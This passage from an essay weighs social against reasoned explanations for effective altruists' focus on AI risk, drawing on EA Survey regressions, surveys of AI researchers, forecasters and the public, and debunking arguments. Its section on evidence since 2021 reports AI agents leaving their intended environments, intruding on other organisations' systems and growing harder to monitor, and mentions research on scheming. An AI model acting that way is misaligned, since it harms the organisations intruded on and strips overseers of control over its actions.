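A professor of computer science told the same researchers that "maybe if I were a better person" he would spend more time on AI safety. He had decided against it because he would lose his funding and have to support fewer students. He appears to have accepted at least some of the moral case without acting on it. Researchers at his university at that time had financial and reputational reasons to avoid working on AI risk. A sociological explanation therefore has to account for people who took up the work against their own interests, as well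 as those whom donors later paid.

Other members were not fully persuaded by the argument. One interviewee doubted that the Against Malaria Foundation offered the highest expected value but still gave mostly to it, because the enormous values that longtermists calculate seemed "kind of like magic numbers". A fellow at Bostrom's institute accepted more of longtermism but was still uneasy. He hoped that he and his colleagues were following the evidence and had not joined "a weird longtermist cult".

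We can't tell from these interviews how common each path is, but they show that people in the same circles, who had met the same arguments, disagreed about how far to trust a calculation based on very uncertain numbers. Karnofsky once shared the malaria donor's view. He changed his mind partly because he learned that leading researchers on AI risk thought the scenarios they feared had at least a 1% chance of happening, and often at least 10%, rather than a minute one.

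### A cause that has outgrown the movement

In an October 2025 essay, MacAskill worried that AI safety had outgrown effective altruism. He wrote that AI safety had become a field with its own institutions, that its groups were often displacing effective altruism groups at universities, and that some people now regarded the movement as a relic. Others wanted the movement to return to global health and farm animals. He proposed instead that effective altruists help society through the whole transition to advanced AI, including problems that AI safety researchers tend to neglect. His examples included the concentration of power in a few hands, the welfare of AI systems, and the governance of outer space. He suggested that about 15% of members should work mainly on such problems for now, and more later.

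The proposal bears on whether members are following reasons. Someone who chose AI safety because it was neglected should become less attached to it as other people arrive, whereas someone who chose it for the companionship or the salary should stay. MacAskill pointed out that some employers now offered starting pay of about $1 million a year, including shares, for technical safety research, and he used the crowding as a reason to go elsewhere, as the movement's own method recommends. But nearly all the problems on his new list arise from advanced AI, so a critic could reply that he had only found new reasons to stay with the same subject. MacAskill said he had not switched from effective altruism to AI, but was applying effective altruism's principles to a world that had changed.

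A commenter objected that the movement did not need a steady supply of new causes. He wrote that members were doing a great deal of good with the old ones, and that GiveWell had just raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, more than ever before.

Another member had a more troubling complaint, prompted partly by 80,000 Hours' turn to AI. He thought many former effective altruists had stopped asking how to do the most good and now treated AI safety as the goal itself. He gave a partly fictionalised example of a retreat where only three or four of the 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, when he would once have expected about 70%. He had also met people who had finished a well-known introductory course on AI risk and seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. In his view, people at the top of the field now earned respect through think tanks and meetings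 with officials, and newcomers copied them. He wanted people who work on AI to look regularly at factory farming and at children dying of preventable diseases, and to explain why their project mattered more.

MacAskill agreed that very few people were still comparing causes. If so, the defenders' account fits the people who chose AI ten years ago better than those who are joining now. Karnofsky had to weigh AI against pandemics, farm animals and immigration policy before he could justify spending money on it, whereas a student who joins an AI safety group at a university with no effective altruism group may never have to compare AI with other causes.

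## What surveys show about who in the movement puts AI first

Karnofsky's case and a few dozen interviews can't show how many other members followed the same path. The EA Survey covers far more people. In the 2024 round, about 1,850 respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. They also said how they would divide the movement's resources among longtermist causes, people in the near term, animals in the near term, and everything else. Rethink Priorities then ran regressions to estimate how much each of six characteristics matters among people who are alike in the other five: age, year of joining, being white, being a man, being a student, and being highly engaged with the movement.

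### Engagement and demographics

Engagement was by far the strongest predictor of which causes people favoured. On average, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% of the resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among less engaged respondents. The gap was wider for helping people in the near term, to which highly engaged respondents gave 29.6% and less engaged respondents gave 45.8%. Men gave only slightly more to longtermist causes than other respondents, and age, ethnicity and year of joining made no substantial difference. The longtermist category explicitly included global catastrophic risks, so someone who expected an AI disaster within ten years would probably have allocated resources to it too.

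Demographics had mattered more two years earlier, in the 2022 *EA Survey*. Rethink Priorities scored each respondent by taking their average rating for AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other existential risks and subtracting their average for poverty and mental health. Engagement again had the largest effect on this score, but men, younger people and, by a slight margin, white people also scored higher. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women called AI the top priority, while 7.9% of men and 15.7% of women chose climate change.

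These results give some support to Crawford's idea that comfortable people worry about AI because little else threatens them, but the support is weaker in 2024 than in 2018. The questions changed between rounds, so it isn't clear that the gap between men and women has closed. The regressions may also hide part of the gap. If men find the movement's talk about AI more appealing than women do, they may go to more of its conferences and so count as highly engaged. Their priorities would then appear in a regression as an effect of engagement, even though being male had contributed to both.

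In *EA Survey 2020*, Moss and Schmiess found that among more engaged respondents, men and everyone else rated longtermist causes about equally. Women may come to share men's view of these causes as they become deeply involved, or women who don't share it may be less likely to become involved. At every level of engagement, respondents who were not men still rated causes such as poverty higher than men did.

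The surveys also allow a rough test of self-interest. If people favoured AI because they hoped for a job in it, students should favour it more than people who have settled into other careers. In 2022, being a student made little difference to support for any cause. In 2024, students gave slightly less to helping people in the near term, which weakly fits the self-interest explanation. The test can't detect a motive that appears only after someone has taken a job in AI safety, because employees of the movement's organisations count as highly engaged.

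### Field of study, LessWrong and the way in

Matthews's original complaint was about computer science majors, and the surveys have never tested it properly. Rethink Priorities left field of study out of the regressions in its *EA Survey 2019* because its researchers worried that any choice of subjects would look like cherry-picking. They initially included it in a separate analysis of which answers tend to occur together, where people's level of activity in the movement stood out but their subject did not. That analysis accounted for only about 14% of the variation, so it is weak evidence against the idea that programmers are especially drawn to AI risk.

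LessWrong membership was a stronger predictor. With the other characteristics held constant, the odds of calling AI the top priority were 2.5 times as high for LessWrong members as for non-members (plausible range 1.8 to 3.4). When respondents had to choose one broad area, members were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future. One would expect a founder effect to produce this pattern, since Yudkowsky wrote much of the site's early material. But people who already feared AI had a good reason to join LessWrong, which probably explains part of the association.

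Members' priorities also varied with how they joined the movement. In 2018, those who joined through Giving What We Can were more likely to put global poverty first, while those who came through 80,000 Hours or a personal contact were more likely to choose AI. The 2019 results were similar, and people 80,000 Hours had coached were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future than people it had not.

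Support for prioritising AI also varies by location. McCormick (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, reported that 62.7% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. Bay Area residents made up 3.7% of respondents but 9.6% of those who put AI first. Many of the organisations that work on AI risk were also based there, so people may have moved to the area because they were already concerned about AI, or become concerned through their neighbours.

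A member's sex, age, politics, diet, forums and route into the movement together predict rather little about their priorities. The 2018 models accounted for at most 17% of the variation, and the 2019 models for between 2% and 15%. This is discouraging for critics who expect to predict members' causes from their backgrounds, but defenders can't attribute the remaining variation to reasoned argument, because the models also left out close friends, employers and temperament.

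### Beliefs that go with the priority

Since 2022, Rethink Priorities has also asked whether people agree with certain ideas. People who agree with one of the following four tend to agree with the others: that effects on the very long-term future matter most, that low-probability, high-impact projects are worth supporting, that one should be roughly neutral about risk, and that most of the future's value lies in digital minds. Someone who is neutral about risk treats a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives as equal to saving ten for certain. In both 2022 and 2024, people who agreed with these ideas rated AI higher and global poverty lower.

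Cremer and Kemp argued that such values determine which dangers people put first, and the correlation supports this, at least for AI. The same ideas barely correlated with ratings for pandemics and nuclear weapons, although longtermists have as much reason to prevent extinction by a virus as by a machine. This is probably because many people who reject longtermism also fear pandemics and nuclear war, which have killed people or come close to it. When the case for AI risk rested mainly on argument, it appealed more to people who were comfortable acting on an argument.

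Longtermism explains the recent rise in concern about AI much less well. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that the long-term future was the most important consideration and 37% disagreed, with few in the middle. By 2024, average agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while ratings for AI had risen. Growing enthusiasm for future generations therefore did not cause the increase. Progress in AI could have raised the ratings, as could the departure of people who cared about other causes.

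Respondents who gave AI a high priority were also more likely to reject the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. In 2022, only 23% of all respondents agreed with that idea and 46% disagreed. Karnofsky had reached a similar position by 2016. People who trust their own judgement may find it easier to accept an unpopular conclusion, but those who have already accepted one also have a motive to think less of the experts who disagree. Because the survey asked both questions on the same day, its results can't show which attitude came first.

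### Members who changed cause

In 2019, 42% of respondents had changed cause since joining. Of these, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. The finding that 54% of them moved to the long-term future is partly an inference, because Rethink Priorities asked what people had once prioritised and then looked at which broad area they chose when limited to one. Someone who had switched from AI to pandemics would therefore count as having moved to the long-term future.

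The same answers give a rough idea of how much recruitment and conversion each contributed. Among people who chose the long-term future, 55% had changed cause since joining, while 45% remembered having the same priority when they arrived. Only 16% of those who chose global poverty had come to it from another cause. Members who changed cause therefore moved mostly toward the long-term future, but a large part of its support came from people who already prioritized it when they joined.

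Memory may distort these figures. In a discussion of *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, one member said they had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 but hadn't known how to act on it until much later. Other people may have taken this member for a recent convert.

Answers given at the time are better evidence. In *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time*, Hurford and Barnett (2017) used scrambled email addresses to anonymously match 184 people who took the survey in both 2015 and 2017. Over the two years, 36 of them raised AI to a top or near-top priority and only 7 lowered it from that level. For global poverty, 9 moved up and 17 moved down. Recruitment and departures can't explain changes among the same 184 people, so at least some members changed their minds.

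The panel doesn't show why members' priorities changed. Between the two surveys, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players and Open Philanthropy began to favour AI, so members would have moved in the same direction whether they were persuaded or conforming. People who answer twice are also likely to be more committed than average, and the panel excludes anyone who left the movement between the surveys.

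Hurford and Barnett also found that about half of the members who had joined by 2013 rated AI a top or near-top priority in 2017, a higher proportion than among later arrivals. The gap may reflect longer exposure, but each year's recruits also seem to have arrived with somewhat different views, since newcomers were less keen on poverty as a cause than veterans in 2015 and keener in 2017.

### Why engaged members might differ

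Persuasion, socialisation and selective departure all predict that engaged members will rate AI higher than less engaged members do. Engaged members have read more of the arguments and have more friends in the movement, and people who care most about poverty may have left because they were tired of hearing about AI. This gap is therefore not evidence for any one of the three explanations over the others.

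Some evidence suggests that people leave the movement over its choice of causes. Moss wrote in the discussion of the 2020 results that disagreement over causes was the second most common reason people gave in 2019 for losing interest in the movement. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reports that 22% of respondents who explained their dissatisfaction named cause prioritisation as a very important reason, and 16% named an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. *EA Survey 2022* likewise found that people who favoured longtermist causes were more satisfied with the community than those who favoured near-term ones. One reader of the 2020 results reported knowing many people who had lost interest partly because they thought the movement was replacing concrete good with speculation.

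Evidence of socialisation is more anecdotal. In the discussion about leaders' priorities, one member who might have looked like a convert to longtermism said they were fairly agnostic about it and had put the community's preferences first. They thought others might have felt they had to appear longtermist to keep access to the community. *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* took the close match between leaders and engaged members as a sign that the leaders represented them. Several commenters replied that the match would not be good news if people who disagreed had left or deferred.

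*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a separate survey in which nearly all respondents were highly engaged, yet they rated AI risk as less promising than global health and animal welfare. They had expected the community to be keener on AI than it was. Respondents rated how promising each cause seemed, while Rethink Priorities asks how much priority or money each should get, so the two surveys may not conflict. But if members overestimate how much their peers care about AI, some may be conforming to a majority that is smaller than they think.

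Persuasion has some support too. Engaged members also give higher ratings to animal welfare, though it offers far less money and far fewer jobs than AI. The arguments for helping hens and for preventing an AI catastrophe both lead to unusual conclusions, and people who spend a lot of time on such arguments might well accept more of them. Socialisation could also explain the pattern, since members could adopt both causes from friends.

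Rethink Priorities' measure of engagement makes the gap even harder to interpret. Respondents rate their own engagement on a five-point scale. Examples of the highest level include leading a local group or working for an effective altruist organisation, and examples of the next include attending a conference or applying for careers advice. A doctor who donates half her salary to malaria charities but never goes to a meeting might place herself in the middle. One reader of the 2022 results complained that the scale makes people who care about global health look less engaged when they are just as committed.

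Moss agreed that engagement is different from commitment, but said that other measures gave the same result. For example, people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge favoured longtermist causes more than those who had not, even though the pledge originally covered only poverty. *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* itself raised the possibility of circularity, but found much the same priorities among users of the movement's forum. The definition probably exaggerates the gap, but is unlikely to have created all of it.

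### How an average can rise while every opinion stays the same

In a hypothetical movement of 100 members, 30 put AI first and 70 put malaria first. Over five years, 5 of the AI supporters leave, mostly because they are busy. Of the malaria supporters, 35 leave, some because they are busy and the rest because the conferences no longer seem to be about malaria. Then 40 new people join, with the same mix of views as the original members.

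| | AI first | Malaria first | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original members | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Those who leave | 5 | 35 | 13% |
| Those who stay | 25 | 35 | 42% |
| Those who join | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| Members after five years | 37 | 63 | 37% |

The share of members who put AI first has risen from 30% to 37%, although nobody has changed their mind. If people keep leaving at the same rates and newcomers arrive with the same mix of views, it will reach about 42% after another five years. A survey would also find that 42% of long-standing members put AI first, compared with 30% of newcomers. Someone who saw only those two figures could easily conclude that staying longer leads people to put AI first.

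In the real movement, selective departure can't be the only cause, because the 184 people whom Hurford and Barnett followed changed their own ratings. How much it contributes is unknown, but Moss suggested a way to estimate it. The rate at which people say they switch from near-term to longtermist causes can be used to predict how many near-term supporters should remain in later surveys. If far fewer remain than predicted, the others have probably left.

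The growing share of highly engaged respondents can be ruled out as a major cause of the rise in AI's average rating. The proportion who called themselves highly engaged rose from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, which should have raised the average because engaged people favour AI. But if the nine-point gap in how highly engaged and less engaged respondents divided resources in 2024 had also existed in those years, the extra engaged respondents would have added only about one percentage point to the longtermist share. AI's ratings also rose within both groups over the period, though this could be because sceptics left each group.

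Changes in who answers the survey could have a similar effect. Around 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022, and about 1,850 in 2024. Members who lost interest after FTX collapsed were probably among the first to stop answering, and they may have had different priorities from those who continued. *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community* estimated that even among engaged members, only about 40% took part in 2019, partly by comparing how many people from particular organisations responded with how many worked there.

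### What a panel study would need to measure

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, starting when they first hear of the movement, and keep questioning those who leave. If researchers relied on the movement's own newsletters and forums to find people, they would lose those who leave, who matter most for measuring selective departure. If former members still fear AI after losing touch with their friends in the movement, their belief probably did not depend on those friendships.

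The researchers would also need to ask about the beliefs behind each person's ranking of causes, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is, when it might happen, whether extra work would help, and how much future people matter. Someone who has been persuaded should change at least one of these beliefs before changing her ranking, while someone who has followed her friends might change her ranking first and adopt beliefs that support it later. To see which changed first, the researchers would have to repeat the questions every few months. They would also have to record what people had read, which causes their closest friends favoured, and whether anyone had offered them a grant or a job.

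Even then, people choose their friends and their reading, so an experiment would be more convincing. Many groups introduce newcomers through discussion courses, and the organisers could randomly assign them to leaders who favour AI, animals or global health, while giving everyone the same reading. If the newcomers' priorities still followed their leaders' a year later, that would be strong evidence of socialisation. A second experiment could keep the leaders the same and vary the quality of the arguments. If people respond to reasons, a good argument for AI risk should persuade them much more than a bad one would.

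The study would also need a comparison group of people with similar education and occupations who never joined the movement. They would have seen the same advances in AI since 2022, but without the movement's conferences, grants or friendships. If their concern rose as fast as the members' did, the movement's social life would explain little of the recent increase.

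## Whether people outside the movement reached the same view

If effective altruism's social make-up alone produced its members' fear of AI, people without ties to the movement should seldom share that fear. Nobody has assembled the comparison group needed to test this, but many people outside the movement have said what they think about AI.

The answer depends on which belief we compare. Worry about AI causing fraud or job losses is common and has little to do with effective altruism. The useful comparisons are about whether people think there is some chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower everyone, and whether they rank that danger above other problems, as 35% of surveyed effective altruists did in 2024.

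### Forerunners

Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a similar warning in 1960. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes Wiener's fear that as machines grew more efficient, the catastrophe of their dominance would come "nearer and nearer", and traces today's concern with existential risk back to cybernetics. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs a still cleverer one, and so on.

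None of them could have got the idea from effective altruism. Good's paper instead influenced the movement through Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who built on it. All three men had trained as mathematicians, which fits the suggestion that people used to abstract reasoning take this danger seriously sooner than others do. But none of them made preventing it his main work, and Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine soon.

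### AI scientists

Stuart Russell asked in his AI textbook, first published in the 1990s, what would happen if the field succeeded. He publicly endorsed concern about AI risk in 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy funded his centre, so its money cannot explain his view.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most important cases, because their work on neural networks made modern AI possible. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and said recent language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. The same year, Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Both men said their life's work might end in disaster, which is hard to explain as self-interest. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them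 for the same research, thinks the danger is negligible.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known people's estimates of the chance of doom, which they do not all define in the same way.

| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% |

The three people at the top have long ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community, and the three at the bottom became known for work outside those communities. Social ties may have raised the insiders' estimates, or people with high estimates may have been more likely to form those ties. Either way, Hinton's and Bengio's estimates are high enough to justify a lot of work on the problem.

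In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies also signed a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing it (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The statement does not mention extinction, but some researchers do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. These researchers know the technology better than almost anyone, but they are poor examples of outsiders, because many effective altruists work at Anthropic and Hubinger used to work at Yudkowsky's institute.

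### Surveys of AI researchers

Famous scientists may not be typical, so surveys are a better guide to what the field thinks. In the best-known survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people in 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises the 1,321 answers to the survey's most general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median probability was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

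Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that such questions promote the idea they ask about, and discusses the survey alongside effective altruism's growing focus on AI. The wording probably did prompt some people to put a number on something they had never considered, but respondents could write zero, and some did.

Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large that effect can be. It reports a Harvard survey that put almost the same question to people who had chosen to attend an event on AI risk. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' median. The comparison is rough because the Harvard survey came more than two years later and asked people to choose a range instead of writing in a number.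 Still, if mainly worried researchers had answered the 2023 survey, its median would probably have been well above 5%.

Researchers at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, while 9% thought the reverse. The survey also asked, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting 3,718 answers by hand.

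| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Karanam concludes that media attention to extinction misrepresents what researchers think. The two surveys are compatible, however, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Her figures are evidence against the idea that AI researchers share effective altruists' priorities, but they provide little evidence about whether researchers think extinction is possible. Even the comparison of priorities is imperfect, since effective altruists favour neglected problems and might fund work on a danger partly because few researchers name it.

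Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Researchers could want that without fearing extinction, but their support is striking because their careers depend on the field.

### Forecasters

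The views of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, are useful evidence because most of them have no stake in AI. They have been much less worried about extinction than specialists. Kauk notes that the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI differed about tenfold in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

Critics can reasonably cite this gap between specialists and superforecasters. The tournament recruited many of its specialists through organisations that work on existential risk, so the specialists' higher estimates may partly reflect who goes into that work. But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting unprecedented events decades ahead.

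In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a new panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its paper *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
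|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, so a 10% chance of losing at least that many by 2100 means an expected loss of at least 80 million lives, or roughly a million a year. At the 2% chance that experts gave for slow progress, the expected loss falls to around 200,000 a year. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so on scale alone these forecasts put AI ahead of malaria if progress is rapid and behind it if progress is slow, without counting future generations. The forecasts don't show whether another dollar would do more good spent on AI than on malaria nets.

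The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. This is the closest that outsiders in these surveys come to ranking AI first, though only among catastrophes.

The superforecasters considered smaller AI disasters at least as likely as the experts did. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Both groups therefore expect AI to do serious harm, and their disagreement about extinction in the 2022 tournament was probably over how easily such harm could grow until it killed everyone.

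### The public

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI could destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo News in October 2025 thought this somewhat or very likely. In September 2026, a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults found that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance of it. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 17% were almost certain AI could wipe us out and 22% saw little or no risk. Among Kamala Harris voters, 70% saw at least a moderate chance, as did 60% of Donald Trump voters.

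Many Americans also want AI companies to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down or stop. Differences in wording account for some of that range. Quinnipiac University got 77% when it asked whether companies should slow down or stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems, while CBS News and YouGov got 55% with a question that didn't mention safety.

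These figures count against the claim that only comfortable technologists fear extinction by AI. The American public is not mostly young, male or trained in philosophy, and few Americans have read Bostrom.

But agreeing with a pollster has no consequences, and people's answers are not very consistent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public gave a 35% chance to an AI disaster that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. Anyone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity should give a much higher number, unless they expect that to happen after 2050. Many people who call extinction likely are probably expressing unease rather than giving an estimate.

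Voters don't treat AI as the most important problem either. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were their top priorities before the November 2026 midterm elections. The public therefore agrees with effective altruists that AI might destroy humanity, but not that preventing this should come first.

### How independent the outsiders are

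Agreement is much weaker evidence when people have copied one another. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to warn of a danger that is real as of one that is not. If five experts reach their conclusions independently, their warnings multiply the odds that the danger is real by 3⁵, or 243. If four of them trust the first, the odds only triple.

Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and they agreed with each other far more closely than the researchers had. But Kauk thinks they were probably repeating an average of what people have written, as adjusted by the models' developers, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

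In 2023, hundreds of prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy funding, organised the statement. Gebru linked Bengio's change of mind about AI risk to a conversation with Max Tegmark. After Hinton and Bengio had spoken publicly, less famous scientists could adopt their view on trust.

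The movement and its allies have also shaped the surveys. Müller and Bostrom carried out an early survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, while they were researchers at Bostrom's institute, and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Open Philanthropy has supported the Forecasting Research Institute. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute supported the survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

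A funder cannot dictate people's answers, but it can decide whether they are asked about catastrophe or about biased software. The contrast between AI Impacts and University College London shows how much the choice of question matters. Answers to a question about extinction are good evidence of whether people think it is possible, but not of how much they think about it.

Scepticism can spread socially too. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Young computer scientists in 2015 had good professional reasons to keep quiet about AI risk, so their silence was no more independent than effective altruists' agreement. Russell, Hinton and Bengio went against their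 profession's consensus, so their testimony deserves more weight than the number of signatures on any statement.

### Researchers on safety and on ethics

Researchers on AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, know the technology well and have strong reasons to look for its dangers. Many consider talk of extinction a distraction. If they rarely work with safety researchers, each group may be missing the criticism it most needs.

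Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled a paper as purely about safety or purely about ethics if it matched only one list of keywords, and labelled authors in the same way based on their papers. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, significantly more than expected by chance.

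Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between AI safety and AI ethics as fragile, because a few people provide most of them. The top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few authors with very many co-authors. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

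The study supports the complaint that AI safety researchers are insular, but ethics researchers are nearly as insular. Its safety category extends far beyond effective altruism because it includes technical work on making systems robust, which many people do without thinking about extinction. The study also omits preprints and forum posts, where researchers close to the movement often publish first, so their circle could be more closed than it appears here.

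Co-authorship patterns cannot establish whether the two groups' isolation from each other caused their different fears or resulted from them. Roytburg and Miller find that the fields' subjects overlap considerably, and they infer that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. If they are right, which of AI's harms researchers study depends partly on whom they know, and this applies equally to those who study bias and those who study extinction.

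### Evidence since 2021

When Cremer and Kemp called the case for AI risk speculative in 2021, no advanced system was known to have escaped its developers' control. Such incidents have since occurred. Hendrix notes that over several months in 2026, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's agents left their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused part of its development work. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions during tests and internal use. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor.

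These reports support one premise of the argument for AI risk, that developers cannot reliably make capable systems do only what they intend. Some of the reports come from companies with a commercial interest in appearing to control their products. Sceptics who once dismissed the premise as science fiction now have to explain why such failures will stay small.

The incidents do not show that AI will cause human extinction. For that to happen, AI systems would need the ability to kill or overpower everyone and a reason to do it, and people would have to fail to stop them in time. A program that works around a restriction to finish its task does not necessarily have the goal of escaping human control.

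Researchers who expect rebellion may also see it too readily. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into their animals' signs. The paper warns that a small, close-knit group has written most of the work on scheming. When an AI system breaks into another company's computers, that company can confirm the intrusion, but what the system was trying to do remains open to interpretation.

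Hinton and Bengio warned publicly about AI almost nine years after Bostrom's book came out, and both say that the abilities of new AI systems changed their minds. The effective altruists who had made AI their top priority by 2016 acted on the argument before those systems existed. Few outsiders were willing to do that, and the movement's social make-up may help to explain effective altruists' early commitment.

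## Whether a social cause discredits a belief

If the sociological explanations are right, a typical effective altruist who puts AI first would have chosen another cause with different friends, reading lists and donors. Critics draw conclusions of very different strength from this. The mildest is that her belief has social causes. A stronger one is that the movement's agreement about AI is weak evidence of danger, because its members would probably have agreed anyway. The strongest is that the danger is probably not real. Cremer and Kemp took care not to go that far, but Cegłowski came close with his argument about strangers in robes.

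A debunking argument is an argument that a belief's origin is a reason to trust the belief less. Whether it succeeds depends on what the origin reveals about the quality of the thinking behind the belief.

### The genetic fallacy and its limits

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false merely by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene molecules are rings from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was no reason to accept or reject the idea, which chemists could test in other ways.

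A belief's cause can also be a reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers its name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. The causes of effective altruists' concern about AI might likewise include some good reasons for it. To debunk the concern, a critic has to show that its causes would have produced it whether or not AI was dangerous.

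Scott Alexander complained that the mathematician Cathy O'Neil had sorted futurists into types, such as optimists and pessimists, without making a real argument about the future. *Defense against discourse*, a blog post, partly defends her. According to the post, O'Neil sees the futurists' ideology as a way of forming coalitions and thinks only a sucker would debate it on its merits. Someone who has no time to check all such arguments can sensibly ignore them. But ignoring them teaches her nothing about the future, so it can't justify concluding that the futurists are wrong.

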